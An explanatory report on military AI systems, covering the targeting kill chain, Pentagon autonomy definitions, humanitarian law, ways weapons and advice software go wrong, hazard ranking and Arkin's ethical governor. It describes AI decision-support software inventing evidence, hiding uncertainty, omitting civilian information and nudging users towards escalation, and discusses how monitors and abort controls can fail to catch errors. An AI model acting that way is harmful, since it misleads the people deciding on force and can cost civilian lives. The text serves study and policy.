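# Defining unacceptable behaviour of military AI systems and keeping meaningful human control

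## What are military AI systems, and what law governs an attack?

Military AI systems are computer systems that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise require human perception or judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in drone footage, ranking possible targets or steering a munition. Many are used for office work, logistics or translation. The disputed ones are closely connected to the use of force and fall into two broad groups. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends information, targets or actions, but leaves the decision to a person.

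Autonomous weapons predate the current interest in AI. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition includes mundane systems that have existed for decades. The scale has grown, however. Drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a summer 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, though most of those drones still need a constant link to a human pilot. The US military has used its Maven Smart System software for targeting since at least 2019, when, Just Security reports, it played a part in the operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, limits whom and what anyone may attack, whatever tools they use.

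### One attack, from detection to damage assessment

Militaries use dynamic targeting when they detect a possible target they had not planned to attack, such as a truck-sized vehicle that a surveillance drone picks up on a road behind enemy lines. In deliberate targeting, planners choose the target and schedule the strike, usually three or four days ahead. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides dynamic targeting into six steps, called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The edition cited here predates a May 2026 revision that added requirements on limiting civilian harm, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026).

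Finding means using a sensor to detect something that meets criteria commanders set beforehand. At this stage, it is only a possible target. Image-recognition software can do this more or less alone, scanning hours of video and flagging whatever resembles a military vehicle.

To fix the target, analysts turn more sensors on the vehicle and establish what it is and exactly where it is. They need a positive identification, which may come from its appearance, its electronic emissions or its failure to answer a radio query from friendly forces. The doctrine separates three levels of knowledge: whether the thing is friend, foe or neutral, what type of platform it is, and, when possible, what it intends. Its movement relative to friendly forces, for instance, may indicate intent. Software can propose an answer at each level, but a guess about intent is based on much weaker evidence than a guess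 about whether the vehicle carries a launch rail.

Tracking keeps the vehicle in view, and automatic trackers do this routinely. If the sensors lose the vehicle, the staff may have to fix its position again, or even find it again, since the truck that comes out from under a bridge may not be the one that went in.

The fourth step, confusingly also called "target", involves most of the deliberation and is often the longest. Staff decide what effect they want, choose a weapon to achieve it, estimate the collateral damage, and check the vehicle against the law, the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how the force may fire), and the lists of places where strikes are prohibited or restricted. Then they obtain approval. A commander can delegate the authority to approve a strike to whichever post has the best information about the situation, but certain sensitive targets need a decision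 from above the joint force commander. Software may recommend the weapon, calculate the likely damage and compare coordinates with the lists, but with a decision-support system, a person still gives the approval.

In the engage step, someone confirms that the vehicle is hostile and sends the order, and the operator of the chosen weapon receives it, understands it and fires. An autonomous weapon can find, fix, track and engage a target by itself after launch, so people must give their approval earlier. They approve a kind of target in a certain area, without having seen this truck. In the last step, assessment, sensors record the result, software may compare images from before and after, and the staff decide whether to strike again.

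The steps can also merge without AI. An armed drone that detects a target may find and fix it almost at once, and its crew may then fire without lengthy coordination. According to the Air Force doctrine, less time means less checking, and a commander may accept more risk, including risk to civilians, when a target poses a grave enough threat.

### The categories of weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), provides the most detailed official vocabulary. It classifies weapons by what is left for the operator to do after activation, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. It defines "target selection" as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

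An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. For example, a crew launches Israel's Harpy towards an area, where it circles until it detects the emissions of an enemy radar and then dives into it. The crew chooses the area and the kind of emitter, but no person selects the specific radar. This definition requires less than the word "autonomous" suggests. Bondar and Mande use a stricter standard, under which a drone needs only a goal and works out its own route, target and method of attack. They find that no one has fielded a fully autonomous drone by that standard, and that Russia's V2U comes closest.

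Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. They select and engage targets by themselves, but are designed to let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. For example, the US Navy's Phalanx gun defends ships against incoming missiles. In its automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at them by itself, and a sailor can stop it.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is designed to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. For example, the operator of a Switchblade, a small munition that a soldier can carry, picks a target on a video feed, and the weapon then guides itself to it. The category also covers "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch, provided that the crew's tactics maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Whether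 a missile counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends partly on how its crew uses it.

A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a case where the term is hard to apply. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. The commander selected that formation, but to hunt the tanks one by one, the drones would have to work out which tanks had belonged to it. The directive does not settle whether that is still semi-autonomous use.

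Decision-support systems fall outside all three categories because the directive covers only weapon systems. It also excludes mines, cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. Maven is the leading example of a decision-support system. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that Maven takes in more than 179 data feeds. She said it could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day with them.

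### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and journalists more often describe the human's role in terms of a "loop". According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop", a supervised weapon has a human "on the loop", and a weapon that needs no further intervention leaves the human "out of the loop".

These labels record whether a person must act, may act or need not act around the moment of firing, but not how much the person knows, how long the person has, or what people decided beforehand. A Harpy crew, out of the loop, may have spent days studying which radars operate in an area and what stands near them. A sailor on the loop beside a Phalanx has only seconds to assess the situation before a missile hits the ship. An analyst in the loop may be approving targets proposed by software too quickly to question them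 much. At 5,000 targets a day, one reviewer working around the clock would have about seventeen seconds for each. Many people share that work, and processing a target is not the same as striking it, but "in the loop" would accurately describe both a seventeen-second glance and a week's investigation.

The labels also cause confusion about what US policy demands. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a contested phrase, and does not contain the words "in the loop". According to the Congressional Research Service, the requirement concerns human involvement in how, when, where and why a force uses a weapon, and does not mean manual control. The former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists the human-in-the-loop rule among the myths about the policy. Yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official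 said in a statement for Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may well describe current practice, but the directive does not require it, and practice may change. The same article reports that the joint targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 foresees a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

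### Is targeting software a weapon?

Bondar and Mande would redefine an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, whether it is in a munition or runs as the software that commands one. They start from the directive's test, which depends on whether a system selects and engages targets, not on what it is made of. Software can already combine sensor feeds and assign targets to drones, and they expect it soon to select and engage targets with no operator in the loop. The practical argument for their definition is strong, because if testing and approval rules attach to the munition, officials may examine a drone with great care while nobody applies the same rules to the program that selects its targets.

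Tan favours a smaller change, in which the Pentagon would keep its present definitions but explain how they apply to existing systems, how narrowly a target group must be defined, and how to classify AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders. Tan grants that autonomy may in future lie less in the individual weapon than in the network around it, so the disagreement is partly about how much of the definitions to rewrite now.

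The CSIS proposal is also inconsistent about its scope. Its formal definition covers only software that can engage without further intervention, which excludes a tool like Maven as long as a person approves each strike. Elsewhere, the paper extends the scope to any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which could include route planning or ammunition supply. The narrow definition misses the tools now used most, and it is hard to see what the broad one would exclude.

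Congress has considered getting round the problem by regulating the software without calling it a weapon. According to Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026), the House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would have the Pentagon set requirements for approval, oversight and testing that also cover AI systems influencing operational decisions on the use of force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the extension to mission planning a "big change". A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but no replacement had appeared publicly by early December.

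### The law of attack, and the orders on top of it

The outcome of that dispute does not change the law of attack. IHL places its duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack. The main treaty is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts the core of these duties as customary law.

Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. Fighters are lawful targets, and so are civilians for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action are not. An object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The truck on the road is a lawful target if it is a missile launcher, but not if it is delivering water to a village. A school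 can be a lawful target while troops are firing from it.

Even when the target is lawful, the attack must be proportionate. The attackers must not go ahead if they expect harm to civilians and civilian objects that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The treaty gives no formula for weighing the two. Proportionality is judged by what the attackers could reasonably expect beforehand, so the number of civilians a strike kills does not by itself determine whether it was lawful.

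Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. Attackers must verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They can meet this duty only if someone is still able to notice the problem and stop the attack.

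Rules of engagement apply in addition to the law and are often stricter, because governments also write policy and mission needs into them. They might require two independent sources of identification before anyone fires, or a general's approval for any strike inside a town. No-strike lists also combine law and policy. A reservation to NATO's (2016) targeting doctrine notes that a place may be listed for policy reasons, so attacking a listed place would not always break the law.

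The commander's intent, which states what an operation is for, narrows the choice further. Suppose the truck is a launcher, there are no civilians on the road and the rules of engagement permit the strike, but the commander needs the road intact for an advance the next morning. A strike that damaged the road would be lawful and authorised but would conflict with the commander's intent. The US directive's definition of an unintended engagement includes collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent.

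## What makes a system's behaviour unacceptable?

Engineers need a description of unacceptable behaviour that they can apply to a particular system, because they cannot test a weapon against the law in general. Officials need the same description to decide whether to approve the system. The glossary of U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the obvious place to start. It defines two terms for things going wrong, "failure" and "unintended engagement".

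### Two definitions and three standards

A failure is "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability of the system to perform "as intended or designed". The glossary lists causes including human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys, enemy infiltration of the supply chain and unanticipated battlefield situations. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, noted that the Pentagon had kept this list from the 2012 version, and saw the list as official recognition of the risks of autonomy.

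An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

The two terms only partly overlap. A missile that will not launch has failed, but it has not engaged anything. A radar-hunting drone that attacks a civilian air-traffic radar, because the signal resembles a military one, has worked as designed. This still counts as a failure, but only because of the "or" in "intended or designed", since the crew intended a narrower set of targets than the design allows. Manufacturers therefore cannot defend a weapon just by showing that it meets its specification.

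The directive requires designers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. They need not reach the lowest possible risk by building a weapon that never engages. This is reasonable, since a ship's gun that never fires poses no risk to airliners but can't stop an incoming missile. However, the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level and leaves an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

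Under the clause on collateral damage, the damage must satisfy the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent, so the strictest standard governs. This usually causes no trouble, because each standard narrows the one before it, but they conflict when the commander's intent calls for more force than the others allow. Suppose a commander wants every launcher in a valley destroyed before dawn, the rules of engagement require two independent sources of identification, and a drone has found a launcher with one camera. The drone can carry out the commander's intent only by breaking the rules. Because a commander's intent cannot override the law or orders from above, a specification should rank the standards in the order listed and count holding fire here as correct behaviour. The directive partly covers this case by requiring a system that cannot complete an engagement within its constraints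 to end it or get more input from the operator before continuing.

### Intended, lawful or lucky

A commander orders a drone to destroy the water truck that supplies a village, in order to drive the villagers out, and the drone does so. Nothing has failed, and the engagement was not unintended, because the drone hit the target the commander chose. A tester who worked only from the two glossary terms would find no fault, even though the strike is a grave violation of the law of war. The directive deals with such strikes elsewhere, by requiring everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to obey that law.

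A system's behaviour can also be lawful but contrary to what the commander wants. For example, a swarm that a brigade sends against artillery might also destroy an enemy command vehicle. The vehicle is a lawful target, but the commander wanted it left alone because intelligence staff were listening to its radio. Friendly fire also belongs in this category, because the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions do not protect a force's own troops, and it is the worst case. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how its revised directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or the targeting recommendations of decision-support software.

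Luck can hide a system's unacceptable behaviour. Suppose image-recognition software mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher, but the munition lands in an empty field because one of its fins is broken. The 2012 directive, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, defined an unintended engagement as force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators had not meant to target, so this shot would not have counted. The 2023 text drops those words, so the shot would count even though it missed. Neither version covers a system that hits the right target for the wrong reason. Suppose the software has learned to look for sand, because the launchers in its training pictures all stood on sand, and it then destroys a real launcher in a desert. The same software could later attack a bus driving along a beach.

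A specification can judge a system by its outcomes or by the process behind them, but each has weaknesses as the only test. Outcomes are what victims suffer, and investigators can often count them without knowing how a neural network works inside. If only process is judged, a team can complete every required review and still field a weapon that kills the wrong people. But serious errors may be rare, so a badly flawed system can have a clean record for a long time, and lawfulness does not depend on results alone either.

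A specification needs to cover both process and outcome. A faulty process is unacceptable whatever its outcome, while a bad outcome is a reason to investigate even if the process looked sound. Some lawmakers are moving this way. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, a House subcommittee proposed in May 2026 that the Pentagon track and fix both AI incidents and AI vulnerabilities, which are flaws that may not have hurt anyone yet.

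The following definition fits all these cases. A system behaves unacceptably if it uses force, or leads people to use force, in a way that breaks the law, the rules of engagement or the commander's lawful intent. Its behaviour is also unacceptable if it reaches its output by a process likely to produce such force in similar situations, even if nobody is hurt. The strike on the water truck counts, although the commander was at fault and not the engineers. The definition's weak point is the phrase "similar situations". The software that looks for sand is safe in some places and lethal in others, so testers have to specify which situations they mean.

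### How weapons go wrong

The simplest case is attacking the wrong target, such as a tractor, an ambulance or a friendly vehicle. Better recognition software helps prevent this error, which is what people usually have in mind when they ask how accurate a weapon is.

A strike can also be unacceptable because of its time or place, even if the software identifies the target correctly. A launcher that was alone in the desert at noon may be parked against the wall of a clinic by two o'clock, or its crew may have surrendered. The longer a weapon searches and the further it travels, the more the situation can change after the last human decision, so planners limit the area and duration of the search. In Tan's example of the scattered tank formation, a swarm could break the law while hunting for individual tanks, and Tan points out that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original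 attack would be responsible.

A weapon can cause excessive harm even when the target, time and place are right. It may use too large a warhead, or strike just as a crowd is passing. Harm can also add up across a swarm. Ten drones might each stay within their own damage estimates but together bring down an apartment block, and testing them one at a time would not reveal this risk.

A system can also behave unacceptably by failing to stop an attack, even if the attack was sound when it began. A stop button helps only if the command arrives in time. Suppose a munition is 480 metres from its target and diving at 60 metres a second, which gives the operator eight seconds. If the operator takes four seconds to notice that a bus has pulled up and two to decide, and the command takes one to arrive and turn the munition aside, only one second is left, and a little jamming would use that up.

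The last kind is action under enemy influence. An enemy may capture a weapon's controls or spoof it by feeding it false signals, for instance about its own position. Using a false position to steer a munition into a hospital is far worse than wasting the munition with a decoy, which is an ordinary ruse of war. The result may look like any other strike on the wrong target, but it should be listed separately because the enemy is looking for the flaw and will use it again. Engineers can also estimate the frequency of dust or engine trouble much more easily than that of enemy attacks. Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries seek to use autonomous-weapon incidents to undermine US access and basing.

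### How advice goes wrong

The directive's exclusion of decision-support systems is becoming more important. In January, the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department, set up a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

If officials applied the same glossary to decision-support software, the definition of "failure" would work well enough, but "unintended engagement" would be ambiguous. Suppose a staff officer approves a strike on a building because the software lists it as an arms depot, and it turns out to be a clinic. The officer intended to hit that building but did not intend to hit a clinic, and the definition does not specify which description counts. If intending to hit the building is enough, a strike that follows from bad advice was intended, and the records would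 omit the most typical harm from this software.

A definition of unacceptable behaviour should start with the advice the system gives. The crudest fault is invented evidence, such as a language model's summary that cites a radio intercept nobody made. Outdated evidence is harder to catch because the record is genuine. For example, a system may report that a building is a depot because it was one three years ago. Developers can guard against both faults by requiring the system to link every factual claim to a dated record and flag any record older than a set limit.

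False confidence means that the stated probability is too high. If the software gives each of 100 vehicles a 90 per cent chance of being a launcher, about 90 should turn out to be launchers. If only 60 do, the figures are misleading, and testers can measure the error if they can find out what the vehicles really were. Hidden uncertainty can occur even when the probabilities are right. A ranked list may put one building first and another second without showing that their scores are almost equal, or that both scores depend on the same informant.

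Omitted civilian information is harder still to detect, because every sentence in the recommendation can be true. If the software reports the antenna on the roof but leaves out the families on the floor below, a reviewer who checks each claim will find no error. The remedy is to specify what each recommendation must contain, including an entry for civilians that distinguishes "nobody has looked" from "none seen".

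A system may also push its users towards escalation, a tendency that researchers have studied in language models playing simulated crises. Each recommendation may be lawful and defensible on its own, and the fault shows only over a long series, if the software keeps suggesting strikes and seldom suggests waiting, warning or further surveillance. Testers would have to compare its options with those that experienced staff propose for the same situations. Somebody would still have to decide how much aggression is too much, which makes this fault the hardest on this list to reduce to a pass-or-fail test.

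### The Pentagon's five ethical principles

According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide any. The department's closest equivalent is its five AI Ethical Principles, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020 and which Directive 3000.09 repeats. They call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The directive also orders officials to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the principles into practice, an acknowledgement that they are not requirements yet.

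"Responsible" means that personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. An auditor can check that a named person signed for each stage, but whether that person's judgement was "appropriate" is a matter of opinion. New legislation may not change that. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not specify what the required human judgement would look like.

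The "equitable" principle commits the department to take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. For example, if targeting software mistakes civilian pickup trucks for military vehicles twice as often in one region as in another, testers can measure the difference and set a limit on it.

To be "traceable", a system needs auditable methods, data sources and documentation, and staff who understand the technology well enough. One possible test is to pick fifty of the system's past recommendations at random and ask people who were not involved to reconstruct what data went in, which software version ran and who approved the result. They can do this for a neural network too, but the record may not show why the network gave its answer.

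"Reliable", the term most familiar to engineers, requires a system to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. Testing only within those uses has an obvious weakness, because enemies do not keep to the conditions they assume. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) addresses this with a separate property, robustness, which covers performance both within and outside the intended conditions.

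The "governable" principle matters most for unacceptable behaviour. It requires engineers to design AI that fulfils its intended function, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can be disengaged or deactivated if it shows unintended behaviour. Deactivation is the easiest of these to test. A team can send the abort command hundreds of times, at different distances and with the link partly jammed, and record how often and how quickly the weapon stops. The team also has to specify what stopping means in each phase of a mission, because switching off a drone over a town would make it crash there, and switching off a ship's gun during an attack would leave the crew exposed.

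Detecting unintended consequences is much harder, because a system cannot do it without some representation of what people intended. Software that misclassifies a bus as a launcher will also classify the strike as a success, and using the same software to check for mistakes helps little if it repeats the error. In practice, engineers have to substitute signs that a separate monitor can check, such as a position outside the permitted area, too many shots, or two sensors that disagree. These can all become firm requirements, but checking for them is not the same as detecting unintended consequences, since a strike on the bus might trigger none of them.

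The directive also requires officials to verify, before fielding a weapon, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour that turns up later. The White House memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This is close to "governable", but it does not require the system to detect anything by itself. The memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system the agencies depend on.

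It is uncertain how much weight the five principles now carry. The January strategy requires officials to align all existing AI guidance with it and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Defense One (2026) says the strategy treats responsible AI and ethical considerations as "blockers" for the department to eliminate. This goes slightly beyond the text, which attacks "utopian idealism" under a separate heading and does not mention the five principles. However, the strategy does list testing and certification among the areas where blockers must be removed. It also creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and the five principles are set by policy.

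### Ranking a hazard

The directive also requires weapon developers to use a much older and more exact tool, the military standard MIL-STD-882E (Department of Defense, *System Safety*, 2012). Engineers list each hazard, meaning a condition that could lead to an accident, and rate its severity and probability. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic, which includes any death) through critical and marginal to 4 (negligible). Probability runs from A (frequent) through probable, occasional and remote to E (improbable), with F for a hazard that engineers have eliminated. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, explained to a conference of defence engineers that "improbable" means less than one in a million and that no amount of training can eliminate a hazard.

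A matrix then converts each pair of ratings into a level of risk. For catastrophic hazards, the risk is high if the probability is occasional or greater, serious if it is remote, and medium if it is improbable.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a munition searches for missile launchers. It encounters a civilian tanker truck on one flight in four, and its camera misidentifies the truck as a launcher in 2 per cent of those encounters. The engineers propose adding a radar and allowing the munition to attack only when both sensors identify a launcher. They expect the radar to make the same mistake in 5 per cent of the cases where the camera does.

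| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software labels a civilian tanker truck as a missile launcher |
| Causes | Few tankers in the training images; dust; only one sensor |
| Possible accident | The munition hits the truck and kills the driver |
| Severity | 1, catastrophic |
| Probability per flight | 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, or one in 200: C, occasional |
| Initial risk | 1C, high |
| Mitigation | Require a radar to confirm the identification |
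| Remaining probability | 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00025, or one in 4,000: D, remote |
| Remaining risk | 1D, serious |

Someone must decide whether to accept a serious risk. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The directive's "acceptable levels" therefore depend on that authority's approval and have no fixed numerical threshold.

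The entry also shows some limits of the method. "Remote" covers everything from one in a thousand to one in a million. If planners sent the munition only to areas with a fifth as many tankers, the expected number of wrong strikes in 10,000 flights would fall from 2.5 to 0.5, but the rating would stay at 1D. Category 1 covers both one dead driver and a hundred dead schoolchildren. The 5 per cent figure may be far too optimistic, because a long metal cylinder can resemble a launcher in both radar and camera images.

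Software needs extra treatment because engineers cannot estimate its reliability in the same way as hardware reliability, according to a passage of the standard quoted by LDRA, a maker of software-testing tools. They therefore combine severity with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware, and the result determines how much analysis and testing the software must undergo. A 2023 presentation to the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning and was under revision. The U.S. Air Force (2026) was still using the standard's software categories in a safety supplement that May.

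Under those categories, software that controls a dangerous function without any chance for a person to intervene gets the strictest scrutiny. Software that only informs an operator's decision is classed as "influential" and needs considerably less testing, even if a mistake could kill. The standard requires less testing because a person makes the decision, even if that person lacks the time or information to catch the mistake.

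## Can the judgement that an attack requires be written down as rules?

The hazard entry for the tanker truck counted any strike on it as an accident. But if the truck were carrying fuel to an enemy tank brigade, it would be a lawful target, and the munition's camera might record the same shape, heat and speed. Whether the strike is right or wrong depends mostly on facts outside the picture: where the fuel is going, who is nearby, and what destroying it would achieve that day. Engineers can write a rule about the shape of a truck, but people disagree about whether anyone can write rules for the other judgements, some of which are much harder to encode than others.

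### Judging people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, discusses the difficult cases, including surrender, in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Attackers must spare a soldier who surrenders, but states have never agreed on a single way to surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. Without a flag, the only signal may be a body movement. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands can look much like one who is about to shoulder the rifle and fire.

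Wounds are harder still to judge, because a wounded soldier may not signal anything. The soldier may lie unconscious, wave incoherently in pain, or crawl towards the enemy's lines to get medical help, which a motion detector would register as an advance. Yet a wounded soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target, so the attacker has to judge whether the person is still fighting, which can change within seconds.

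Whether soldiers may attack a civilian can depend on the civilian's motive. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants them for personal gain commits an ordinary crime and keeps a civilian's protection, but one who wants to help the other side is taking a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers may attack the thief for as long as the theft lasts. The two thefts would look the same on camera. In case of doubt, the First Additional Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian. That gives programmers a default, but does not specify how much doubt is enough for the presumption to apply.

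A commander could avoid the thief's case by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. That would not protect the wounded, and the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be aimed at people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that a swarm unable to recognise surrender or wounds could leave no survivors, which may violate the separate ban on denying quarter.

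### Judging objects, and the case of the bus

An object can be a military objective in four ways. Tanks, warships and military radars qualify by their nature. A hill may qualify by its location, and a hotel by its use while troops are sleeping there. A bridge may qualify by its purpose, meaning its intended future use, if enemy forces are about to cross it. In every case, destroying the object must also bring a definite advantage at the time.

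A target profile, the set of sensor features that a weapon uses to identify targets, is well suited to objects that are military by nature. A merchant ship, for example, is unlikely to match the sonar signature of an enemy submarine. But a profile for the utility trucks that enemy soldiers drive would also match the trucks of civilians fleeing the fighting. Judging an object's purpose requires knowledge of the enemy's plans for it, which no sensor on the weapon can measure.

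States discuss autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a time but has returned to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes. Suppose an autonomous weapon is searching for such buses, and its profile is a vehicle about twelve metres long with a row of windows and a warm engine. One bus might spend its day like this:

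| Time | What the bus is doing | Is it a lawful target? | Does it match the profile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Taking children to school | No | Yes |
| 09:00 | Taking forty soldiers to the front | Yes, by use | Yes |
| 11:00 | Driving back empty | Possibly, if the army is about to use it again | Yes |
| 13:00 | Taking wounded soldiers to hospital | No | Yes |
| 15:00 | Carrying shoppers | No | Yes |

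The software correctly identifies a bus all five times, yet at least three of the five strikes would be unlawful. More accurate recognition would not help. If 200 buses of this model run in the district and three are carrying troops, a weapon that attacked the first one it found would have a 98.5 per cent chance of hitting a bus without troops. The profile would also miss the soldiers once their army moved them into lorries.

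A more detailed description of the target would spare the schoolchildren and the shoppers. The weapon could look for uniforms in the windows, or a drone could watch the soldiers board and then follow their bus continuously. But wounded soldiers wear uniforms too, and whether the empty bus at 11:00 is a military objective depends on the army's next order. Partly for this reason, the ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature.

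### The reasonable military commander

Proportionality is the hardest of these judgements, because even complete knowledge of the facts may not settle it. Suppose a missile launcher is beside a farmhouse with a family of four inside, and a strike would probably kill them. If the launcher's crew is about to fire at a city, most commanders would accept that harm. If the launcher has broken down and cannot move or fire until the next day, commanders could wait for the family to leave. The bomb, the launcher and the expected deaths are the same in both cases, but the urgency of the strike is different.

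The usual legal standard is the judgement of a reasonable military commander. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia proposed it in 2000, in a report to the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The committee said that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the same relative weight to military advantage and civilian injuries. The test is roughly whether a competent commander acting in good faith, with the information reasonably available at the time, could have concluded that the expected harm was not excessive.

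Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is hard to reduce to a formula. Military advantage depends on the attacker's plan, so a bridge may matter a great deal just before an offensive and hardly at all a week later. Civilian harm has no clear boundary. According to the ICRC, attackers must count all reasonably foreseeable indirect effects, however distant in time or space. Before striking a power station, they may have to consider the patients of a hospital that would lose its water supply. Harm and advantage also have no common unit of measurement.

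The standard also allows a range of answers, so two reasonable commanders may disagree about a close case and both act lawfully. A formula gives only one result for each set of inputs, but it would be lawful if it always stayed at the cautious end of that range. The committee also expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate. Software could reject a plan to kill a hundred people for the sake of one lorry without being able to decide the close cases.

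Timing is a greater difficulty for autonomous weapons, because their users must make this assessment before launch, without knowing who will be near the target.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to encode the law of attack is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. According to Communications of the ACM, Arkin proposed the project to the U.S. Army Research Office in 2006, and it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use the result. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and it can block any use of lethal force. It works as follows:

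1. The robot's sensors classify a possible target, for instance as a combatant, with a certain level of confidence. If this falls below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire.
2. The governor converts what the robot has detected into short statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
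3. It checks these statements against a list of prohibitions. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without a special two-key permission. Operators load the rules of engagement separately for each mission. If even one prohibition applies, the governor blocks the shot and reports the reason.
4. It looks for an obligation to fire, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the robot holds fire even if nothing forbids the shot.
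5. It tries different weapons and release points, searching for a combination that will destroy the target with the least collateral damage. It then consults a table that gives the most damage it may cause at each of five levels of military necessity.

Arkin's team tested a prototype governor in simulation. In one scenario, an armed drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and its control software proposed an attack. The governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, the target was a convoy near a hospital, an apartment block and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, although anyone in the taxi might die.

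Arkin claims only that such a robot might make fewer unlawful mistakes than people do. A robot has no need to protect its own life, so it can wait for certainty when a soldier who feared an ambush would shoot. It also feels no anger when a comrade dies. Arkin devotes a chapter of the book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) to human failings on the battlefield, which are well documented. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten soldiers and marines reported having mistreated non-combatants.

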